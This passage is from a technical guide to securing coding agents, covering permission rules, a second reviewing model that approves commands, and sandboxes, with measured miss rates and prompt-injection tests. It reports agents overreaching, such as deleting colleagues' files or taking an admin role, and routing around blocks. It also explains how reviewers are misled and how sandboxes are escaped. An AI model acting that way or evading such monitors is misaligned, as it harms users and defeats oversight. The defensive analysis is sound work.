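5. Look for rules that do nothing. Claude Code accepts `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it against a file, so the rule has to be `Edit(docs/**)`. A path that starts with a single slash does not begin at the root of the disk, which takes two slashes. A `.claudeignore` file has no effect.
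6. Look for broad deny or ask rules that cancel narrower allow rules.
7. For each deny rule, identify what would stop the same effect if the command had different text. If nothing would, change the credentials, the server's settings or the sandbox.
8. For each ask rule, recall the last few answers. If they were always the same, decide whether the rule should become an allow or deny rule, bearing in mind that a run of approvals may only reflect habit.
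9. Compare the rules with `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Turn each instruction that names a specific command or path into an enforced rule, and find a hook, a scanner or a server setting for the others that matter.
10. Test the result with commands that should and should not match. Codex rules can include such examples, which Codex checks when it loads the file, and `codex execpolicy check` reports the decision for a given command without running it. Zed has a similar checker in its settings.

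## Letting a second model approve commands

A rule that blocks `git push --force` does so even when the user has just asked for a force-push. A reviewing model reads the command together with the user's messages, so it can allow a force-push that the user ordered and block one that the agent chose on its own. Unlike a rule, the model sometimes gets the answer wrong, and its error rate depends heavily on what the user has said.

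### Which actions reach the reviewing model

Claude Code's auto mode first applies the permission rules and automatically approves file reads and project edits. The reviewing model then judges the remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic leaves project edits unreviewed because the developer can inspect them through version control. But edits can have the same effect as commands that would be reviewed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks. Of the 253 recorded actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which skipped the review. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often achieved the command's effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. A team whose project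 files control live systems can add an ask rule for edits to those files.

Narrow allow rules let fewer commands skip review, but a rule such as `Bash(npm test *)` still approves arguments its author never thought of. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes the `autoMode.classifyAllShell` setting, which suspends all shell allow rules while auto mode is on. The reviewing model then checks those commands too, and each one waits for its decision.

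Agents can also hand part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent's instructions come from the main agent, but in the subagent's conversation they look like a user's request. The reviewing model therefore checks the task before the handover, each action the subagent takes, and the finished work. If it objects to the finished work, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

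### What it reads

The reviewing model sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and the project's `CLAUDE.md`. The harness removes the agent's own prose and the output of its tools.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what the reviewing model reads because the agent might persuade it to approve a command, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that a branch was certainly its own. The reviewing model is also harder to manipulate if it never reads tool output, where planted instructions arrive. It can still catch an agent that follows those instructions, since an upload of passwords that the user never requested looks wrong whatever prompted it.

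Anthropic tried other combinations of input for the reviewing model. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the model worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the model then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

If an agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewing model cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it, because the model does not see command output. Anthropic has since supplied a few facts from such output separately. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and shows the reviewing model whether there is any.

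A separate program scans tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like a planted instruction. An attack therefore has to mislead the agent despite the warning and then produce a command that the reviewing model accepts.

### How it decides

The review has two stages. A fast filter reads the conversation and outputs only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it approves the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most commands pass the filter, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning on only a few.

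Under its instructions, the reviewing model judges what a command would do in practice. It treats joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the model considers the script's contents. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewing model blocked this because the role gave far more access than the user had requested.

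Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user says. The built-in rule blocks sending code or secrets outside the trusted environment, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Soft-deny rules cover other dangerous actions, such as force-pushes and production deployments. A written exception or the user's explicit consent can lift a soft block.

The user has to consent to the specific action. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, and a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an instruction. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. An approval normally covers one action, so a second force-push needs a second approval.

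A user's message can also block commands. If the user writes "don't push until I review", the reviewing model blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. But the model finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time it reviews a command, and the message may be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation, so a restriction that has to last belongs in a deny rule.

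### What follows a block

The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to work around the block. The user gets a notification and can open `/permissions` to let the agent retry. If the reviewing model fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In March 2026, Claude Code ended a scripted run at this point because there was no user to prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action is now skipped and the agent continues.

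### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent reviews less because the sandbox settles most cases beforehand. *Auto-review* explains that the feature replaces the person who would otherwise answer Codex's requests to go beyond the sandbox, and that it grants no new access.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, and other actions that no rule or built-in approval covers | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
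| Evidence | User messages, tool calls, `CLAUDE.md` | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their output |
| Further checks | None of its own, though the harness supplies facts such as git status | Read-only checks, which it rarely makes |
| Repeated blocks | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
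| Overriding a block | The user marks the action for a retry or names it in a message | `/approve` permits one retry, which the reviewing model can still refuse |

Codex and Claude Code differ mainly in the evidence they give the reviewing model. Codex's reviewer can use earlier output to determine who owns a job, which Claude Code's usually can't. But this also exposes Codex's reviewer to text that an attacker may have written.

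*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the feature's use inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, leaving 720 that would have prompted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

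The reviewing model approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved, so it rarely blocks requests that people would allow. The figure is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, because people also approve dangerous commands.

Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on synthetic cases. The reviewing model denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of planted instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the model mostly allowed those cases because the harm was not serious enough.

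### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published three tests of auto mode in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reversed about 810 of the 850 false blocks in the first set. It also approved some dangerous actions that the filter had blocked, including about five of the 52 real ones.

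If a long session sends 500 commands for review, a reviewing model with a 0.4% false-positive rate would wrongly block about two of them. The fast filter alone would wrongly block more than 40, which few developers would tolerate.

The number of dangerous commands the model misses depends on how many of the 500 are dangerous, which these tests do not measure. If only one command is dangerous, it has a 17% chance of running. If five are dangerous and the model's errors are independent, the chance that at least one runs is 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%.

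The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (a 95% Wilson interval). For the session with five dangerous commands, the chance of at least one miss could then be as low as 38% or as high as 83%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. They exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

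In a session with one dangerous command, the developer should expect about three blocks, two of them mistaken. False blocks are inconvenient, and they also reduce safety if the developer learns to override blocks without reading them, as people do when they click through confirmation prompts.

These figures are for a version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default reviewing model is now Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers run the review as part of the agent's ordinary model requests.

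### Later tests

In an August 2026 analysis of flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. Anthropic reports that auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it checked. But the comparison across all sessions depends on how often the monitoring flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, it would have found serious harm in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would have no advantage. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish which mode is safer.

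Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to test coding agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time with full access.

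The perfect score is little evidence of how well Claude Code's reviewing model works, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. In bypass mode, which has no review, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Codex improved much more, but full access removes both the sandbox and the review, so the test can't separate their effects.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were repetitions of 72 scenarios rather than independent trials. Zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4%, whereas zero in 720 independent attempts would put it below about 0.4%. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, wrote in August that he would like more independent confirmation.

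Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on a pilot, found that auto mode's miss rate on its synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewing model.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

The most informative independent test examined what happens when the user's request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the reviewing models in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. Each agent attempted 128 tasks written by Ji, Li and colleagues, which involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up artifacts and branches. Each task has a reference answer that lists the objects the agent may change.

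In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of ticket numbers but doesn't mention ownership. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewing model approved.

That outcome was typical. Claude Code's reviewing model approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorized actions, respectively. Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three products. These tasks therefore provided no good evidence that the reviewing models could distinguish authorized actions from out-of-scope ones. The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each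 one reviewed its own agent's actions.

Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions under different conditions, without running them. A stronger reviewing model did not help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, and its false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

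Giving the models more information didn't reduce the misses either. Across nine models tested with the same procedure, the miss rate was 58% with the standard input, 62% with tool output added, and 59% with both tool output and the current owner and status of each object added.

The explanation is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. A reviewing model can learn that a file belongs to a colleague and still not know that the user wanted to spare colleagues' files. Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and software component. For branches, the sentence named the protected ones. The reviewing models then judged the same actions again:

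| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which is unusual. Making a reviewing model stricter normally trades misses for false blocks.

Stating the scope had an even larger effect on the agents. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks incomplete for other reasons.

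Two causes explain many of the remaining misses. First, a command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number, so a reviewing model that can't read earlier output can't determine whose job it is. In the common procedure, the miss rate on these cancellations was still 60% when the scope was stated, but fell to 4% when the output was added. Anthropic's reviewing model has this limitation because Anthropic chose to hide output from it. The second cause appeared in Codex, which rates both the user's authorization and the risk. It approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized but only medium risk.

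Yang and colleagues tested only complete statements, which they wrote from the reference answers. A real user may forget a limit or get one wrong. All the out-of-scope actions came from ordinary requests, so the experiment did not measure protection against attackers. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of runs when the prompt declared what it was authorized to do, and in 17.1% when the prompt lacked that declaration. The paper interprets this as the agent checking its actions against the declaration and no longer working out limits for itself. If so, the limits a user writes down may do little to stop the agent from crossing one the user left out.

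### Why the miss rates differ so much

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, yet it approved about half of the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded. The two results are compatible because the tests asked for different judgments. These are the miss rates for Claude Code:

| Test | What the reviewing model should have blocked | Missed |
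|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Plainly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real overreaching actions | 17% |
| Ji, Li and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions on ambiguous tasks, counting only those that reached review | 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions, scope unstated | 42% to 67% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same actions, scope stated | 8% |

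A second model can detect from the command itself that uploading passwords to a stranger's server is wrong under almost any reading of the user's request. Deleting old experiment files is harder to judge when the user asked for it and the only problem is that the files belong to someone else. A careful person with the same information would also have to guess whose files they were.

Anthropic examined real overreaching actions that the reviewing model had missed. In most of them, the model had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

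The 89% figure is therefore a poor guide to sessions with many vague requests. Wrong targets were the leading cause of harm in the incidents Wang and colleagues catalogued, so the harder kind of judgment is often needed in practice.

### A check that guarantees nothing

When auto mode appeared in March 2026, Willison objected that he didn't trust AI-based protection against prompt injection, because its answers are not deterministic. He wanted his agents to run in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules.

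The results from Yang and colleagues support his premise. Claude Code's reviewing model judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests, and missed 13, then 10, then 16 of them. Trębacz and colleagues also concede this premise. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer deterministic guarantees.

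The usual reply is that the alternatives people actually use, reflexive approval and bypass mode, also offer no guarantees and stop far less. Willison accepts this for manual approval.

Fixed limits aren't enough to decide whether every command should run. A sandbox that allows access to the team's git server can't block deletion of a colleague's branch while allowing deletion of the developer's own, and a login that can delete one can often delete the other. A person or program has to compare the command with the request. A reviewing model can do this before the command runs, but it has to predict the effects, whereas a system that first tries the command in isolation can review them.

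OpenAI's own configuration of Codex turns on Auto-review, requires a sandbox and limits which network destinations Codex can reach. The sandbox mainly reduces how often Codex relies on the reviewing model's judgment. A command the model approves can run outside the sandbox, and if that approval was a mistake, the sandbox doesn't limit the damage. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command lists the hosts it needs, and approval gives only that command access to them.

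Willison's objection is decisive for any action whose worst effect the developer could not accept. A 10% miss rate is far too high for the production database, and even 1% would be too high. Removing the credential or adding a server-side block prevents such actions even if the model approves them. The reviewing model is better suited to actions whose worst effect the developer could accept, such as deleting a branch that still exists on a colleague's machine.

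### Writing a request that states its scope

The easiest improvement is a more specific request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which details matter by varying the wording of 69 operations tasks while keeping everything else the same. The agents ran without approval prompts. When the request named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the request used a vague phrase such as "the old one", that rate was only 8.6%. Unclear wording about the action itself had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Placing the task on a shared or production system made almost no difference (42.4% and 43.0%), so the agents were no more careful where mistakes would do more harm. The models tested were small or older, and newer models may guess less often.

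A developer should therefore start with the target. Consider this request:

> Clean up the old branches.

The agent has to guess whether the user means local or remote branches, whose branches they are, and what counts as old. A version with its scope stated answers all three:

> Delete my local branches in this repository that are already merged into `main`. Do not delete any remote branches, and keep `release-2`. Write each branch name out in the delete command. If you can't tell whether a branch is mine, ask me.

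The instruction to write out the names helps Claude Code's reviewing model, which receives the delete command but not the list the agent looked up beforehand. For the same reason, a user cancelling a job should give its number and owner, as in "cancel job 4172, which is mine". The last sentence of the branch request tells the agent to ask, which auto mode otherwise discourages.

For the phone number field, the request might read:

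> Add a phone number field to the customer table. Change files only in this repository, and run the migration only against the test database on this machine. Do not connect to the production database or change anything in the cloud account. You may install packages already listed in `package.json`. Push only to the `add-phone` branch. If the task needs anything else, stop and tell me what and why.

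This states the environment and component, as Yang and colleagues' sentences did, and adds the permitted branch. It also tells the agent to ask, rather than look for other credentials, when it lacks a permission. The local test password in `.env` is still needed because it protects production even if both models misread the request.

Limits that apply to every task, such as "migrations run only against the local database", belong in `CLAUDE.md`, which both the agent and the reviewing model read. Developers and organizations can list trusted repositories, storage and internal domains under `autoMode.environment` in their own Claude Code settings. The entries are ordinary sentences, and Anthropic suggests describing the systems as one would to a new engineer. The reviewing model ignores such lists in a project's settings files, because otherwise a downloaded repository could include settings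 that mark its own servers as trusted.

One-sentence policy rules are more useful with examples. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models with such rules, then added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. With the examples, all 23 detected more of the hazards, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. The model he examined most closely interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Three strong models did about as well when he wrote the same limits as paragraphs, so the content seems to matter more than the format. Beno works for a company that sells such a system, and other models wrote and labeled the test cases.

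A rule against touching production could explicitly cover migrations, deletions and configuration changes on the production database, and exclude reading the public status page. Each customized list should include the string `"$defaults"`, because otherwise it replaces Anthropic's built-in entries. For example, a custom soft-deny list without it removes the built-in block on force-pushes. `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules in effect, and `claude auto-mode critique` has a model point out custom rules that are ambiguous or likely to cause false blocks.

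## Limiting what commands can reach

An instruction not to use the production database protects it only if the agent complies or the reviewing model catches the violation. With a sandbox, the operating system blocks the connection regardless of what either model decides. The sandbox limits what the running process can open without interpreting the command, so it also blocks some connections and file changes that the task needs.

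### How the operating system confines a command

When a sandbox is on, the harness starts each shell command with limits on what it can reach, and every process the command starts inherits those limits. If `npm test` runs a script that launches another program, that program can reach no more than `npm test` could.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic, Codex and Claude Code both restrict commands with Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and bubblewrap, a Linux tool. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the computer, in which most folders are read-only and the ordinary network connection is missing. On Linux, Codex also uses seccomp, which filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. On Windows, Codex has a native sandbox, but Claude Code runs commands unconfined unless the developer works in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

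Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code's stays off until the user runs `/sandbox` or changes a setting. The two draw the boundary in slightly different places:

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex's `workspace-write` |
|---|---|---|
| Writable | The project, a temporary folder, folders the user adds | The project, temporary folders such as `/tmp`, folders the user adds |
| Protected inside the project | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, editor settings, git's hooks and configuration | Codex's settings, the whole `.git` folder |
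| Readable | Nearly the whole computer | Files, except those that a permission profile blocks |
| Network | Through a proxy that allows no hosts at first | Off |

The protected paths matter because other programs act on the files in them. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings could add a hook, and hooks run outside the sandbox with the developer's full privileges. Codex protects `.git` more strictly than Claude Code does, so commits have to run outside the sandbox, but sandboxed commands can't destroy the local history. Claude Code allows commits inside its sandbox, so a sandboxed command can damage that history.

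By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read the developer's SSH keys and cloud logins, because Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to block. The network limit may stop the command from uploading a key, but if the command prints the key, the harness sends it to the model's provider with the rest of the output. The user can list files and environment variables to hide. Claude Code can also mask a token, so that the command receives a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to chosen hosts. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. For Codex, OpenAI suggests a profile that makes secret files unreadable while leaving the project writable.

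Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each host that a command tries to contact. It also refuses names that resolve only to certain local addresses, including one that provides credentials on cloud servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both file and network limits. A hijacked agent under file limits alone could send the SSH keys away. If only its network access were limited, it could gain access by changing files that later run outside the sandbox.

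### Installing a package in Codex and Claude Code

Suppose the agent adding the phone number field wants to run `npm install libphonenumber-js`, and the developer has written no rules about installations.

In Codex's `workspace-write` setting, the network is off, so npm can't reach the package registry. Zhong and colleagues observed that Codex first tries a command inside the sandbox and, if the command fails, asks the user for permission to run it outside. If the user agrees, the command runs with the user's full access, and so does any script that an npm package runs during installation.

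The developer can avoid this by allowing network access in the configuration and turning on Codex's `network_proxy` feature with a rule for `registry.npmjs.org`. The installation then runs inside the sandbox without a prompt, and its scripts can write only to the permitted folders. Both settings are necessary because, according to OpenAI, network access is unrestricted without the proxy, and the proxy does nothing while network access is off.

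In manual mode, with the sandbox set to approve commands automatically, Claude Code asks the user to approve the host instead of the whole command. The npm installation starts without a prompt. When npm tries to connect to the registry, the proxy holds the connection while Claude Code asks the user whether to allow that host. "Yes" allows it for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in later sessions too. Either way, npm stays in the sandbox.

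In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts that a command needs, and the reviewing model judges the command and the hosts together. If the model approves, only that command can connect to those hosts. If an installation script tries to contact another host, Claude Code refuses the connection and names the host in the result. The agent can then add the host to the list and retry the command, which the reviewing model judges again.

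Approving one host gives a command much less access than letting it leave the sandbox. In the attack that Kim and colleagues constructed, the malicious package could come from an ordinary registry, so it could still be installed once the user approved that registry. But the later upload would need a host that nobody had approved, and a prompt naming an unknown server gives the user better evidence than the package name did. After a session-wide "Yes", any package from the same registry installs without a prompt unless the developer has an ask rule for `npm install`, which still applies to sandboxed commands.

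### Why only the edge needs a prompt

A person who approves a command has to predict what it will do. That prediction matters less in a sandbox because the user has already accepted the worst that any command can do there. The harness can therefore run sandboxed commands without asking and prompt only when a command needs access to something outside the sandbox.

Claude Code calls this auto-allow. It works even in manual mode, so a shell command can rewrite a project file without a prompt, while changing the same file with the edit tool requires approval. Deny rules and specific ask rules still apply. Users who want the limits without automatic approval can choose the sandbox's "regular permissions" mode.

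Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure appeared in the product announcement, and Anthropic didn't publish the method behind it, including the number of users or sessions, the kind of work they did, or how it measured the earlier rate. A reduction of that size is plausible for work that stays in one project, but other teams may not see the same percentage.

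In OpenAI's later sample of 10,000 Codex actions, the sandbox handled 92.8%. That figure may overstate the reduction in prompts, because many of those actions, such as reading a file, might not have needed a prompt even without a sandbox.

Zhong and colleagues independently compared coding agents on 112 simple file tasks. Codex with its sandbox needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without one, 1.3 for GitHub's Copilot and 2.2 for Google's Gemini. Codex needed none for files inside the project and averaged 0.8 for files elsewhere, not far below Claude Code's 1.1. These are different products with different models, but Codex saved more interactions inside the project than outside it, as expected from the sandbox's design.

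A sandbox removes these prompts because the user accepts the remaining risk. Kim and colleagues showed how much of the reduction depends on that acceptance in another experiment, which counted one approval for every action that a defense could not guarantee to be safe. By that count, a sandbox modeled on Claude Code's needed 10.0 approvals per completed programming task, and a sandbox that allowed everything needed 9.7.

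### What remains exposed

The project directory has to be writable, so a sandboxed command can delete uncommitted work or fill a source file with nonsense. It can also plant code that runs later outside the sandbox. If the agent changes a test and the developer runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the test runs with the developer's full access.

Protected paths reduce this risk only if the list is complete. Kim and colleagues tested prompt injection against an agent that needed no approval to act, assuming that the attacker fully controlled the model once it had read the planted text. A sandbox modeled on Claude Code's stopped 36 of 39 attacks. The three that succeeded were repetitions of one attack, which changed a file defining tasks for the VS Code editor. Claude Code's current list protects the folder containing that file.

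Data can also leave through permitted hosts. A list that includes `github.com` allows downloads of public code, but it can also allow an upload to a stranger's repository. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host name and doesn't examine encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach unlisted hosts by disguising its destination, and recommends a custom proxy that inspects traffic where that matters. An agent limited to reading can still send data out, because a request for a web page can carry data in its address. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that could only read the web but managed to write to a public wiki and communicate with other agents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths and at trust boundaries led Anthropic to revise its designs.

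Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The tools that read files, edit them and fetch web pages follow permission rules instead, so the file-reading tool may still be able to open a folder hidden from shell commands. Hooks run with full access, as do local MCP servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime can confine the whole Claude Code process, as can a container or virtual machine.

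### Upkeep, and the exceptions that undo a sandbox

Anthropic has called sandboxing high-maintenance, and its troubleshooting advice shows why. These are some of the failures it documents for Claude Code:

| What fails | Fix inside the sandbox | Fix that leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| npm can't write to a folder outside the project | Make that folder writable | Exclude the command |
| The test program `jest` hangs | Run `jest --no-watchman` | None needed |
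| `git push` over SSH fails on macOS | Switch the remote to HTTPS | Exclude git's network commands, which can then reach any host |
| `docker` fails | None | Exclude the specific `docker` commands |
| A database client can't reach its server | None for most clients | Exclude one script and require a prompt for it |

A command excluded from the sandbox runs with the developer's full access. A broad exclusion can let the agent bypass the sandbox, particularly if it covers an interpreter or a script in the project, because the agent can write or edit a script and then run it outside the sandbox. Making extra folders writable is similarly risky when they hold programs or startup files that run outside the sandbox.

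The last row of the table applies to the phone number task. Most database clients ignore the proxy, so in the sandbox they can't reach the test database on the developer's machine or the production database, even if the production password is in `.env`. On macOS, one setting allows local connections, but it allows them to every service on the machine. On Linux, a sandboxed command can connect to servers that it started itself, so the cleanest solution there is a test script that starts a temporary database, runs the migration and shuts the database down. Excluding the migration script from the sandbox would be quicker, but the script could then reach the production database.

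People often bypass a sandbox that gets in the way of their work. Zhong and colleagues found a poor fit between the sandbox and the work in 41 of their 290 reports of file misuse. Sandboxes blocked tests, builds and access to graphics processors, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off entirely. These offers are also hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex ordinary commands with hidden destructive effects, the sandbox blocked them, and Codex then asked to run them outside it, in a prompt that showed the command but not the harm it would do.

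In Claude Code, an allow rule can approve a retry outside the sandbox without a prompt. For example, a rule for `npm test`, written to avoid prompts in manual mode, also lets `npm test` run outside the sandbox after a failure. In bypass mode, every retry runs without a prompt. Claude Code also runs commands unconfined by default if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing.

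These settings close both gaps for the phone number project on Linux:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

With these settings, Claude Code won't start without a working sandbox and ignores requests to rerun a command outside it. Shell commands can't read AWS credentials or SSH keys, so the developer has to push commits over HTTPS or by hand. If the developer passes the settings with the `--settings` option, Claude Code also ignores exclusions and any other settings in the repository's own files that would loosen the restrictions.

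The setup is worth testing. The developer can ask the agent to create a file in the home directory with `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which should fail, and decline any offer to retry. Typing the command at Claude Code's shell prompt is not a reliable test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox. In Codex, the `codex sandbox` command runs any given command under the sandbox's limits.

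### What restrictions cost the agent

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents work under such limits. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent had full administrator rights. The middle level removed those rights. The strictest level also made most of the file system read-only and limited the network to 205 domains commonly used in development, plus the agent's own provider. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only ordinary errors.

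All 12 completed a smaller share of tasks at the strictest level, with drops of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in tasks completed but the largest rise in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, and its cost rose by 21.4%.

The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible, so part of the loss was unavoidable. On the other 82, average success was 72.5% at the open level, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under all the restrictions. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from removing administrator rights, which an agent running under a developer's ordinary account usually lacks anyway. For such a developer, the 1.8-point difference between the last two levels is a better estimate of how much file and network limits lower the success rate, at least on these tasks.

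The agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. To see what the agents were doing, Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each at the open and strictest levels with GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, nearly always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling its tools from source when it couldn't download them. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

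Network limits caused most of the recorded refusals. Runs that hit a network limit averaged 10.5 blocked connections, while runs that hit a privilege limit averaged 1.4 refusals. The drop in success was predictable from whether a task's standard solution still worked under the policy. Success fell by 15.8 points on the 32 tasks whose solution no longer worked and by 2.0 points on the 50 whose solution still did. A team can apply the same check by running its own build and tests inside the sandbox before an agent does, then installing whatever is missing.

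The agents in this benchmark could not ask anyone for an exception. A developer supervising an agent could approve a blocked host after the first refusal, so the restrictions should disrupt supervised work less. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents' work, not how much harm they prevented.

### Reviewing effects before they become permanent

A sandbox treats every change inside the project the same way, whether a build script deletes old output or the source code. Two research systems let a command run, record what it changed, and leave the decision about whether to keep the changes until afterward.

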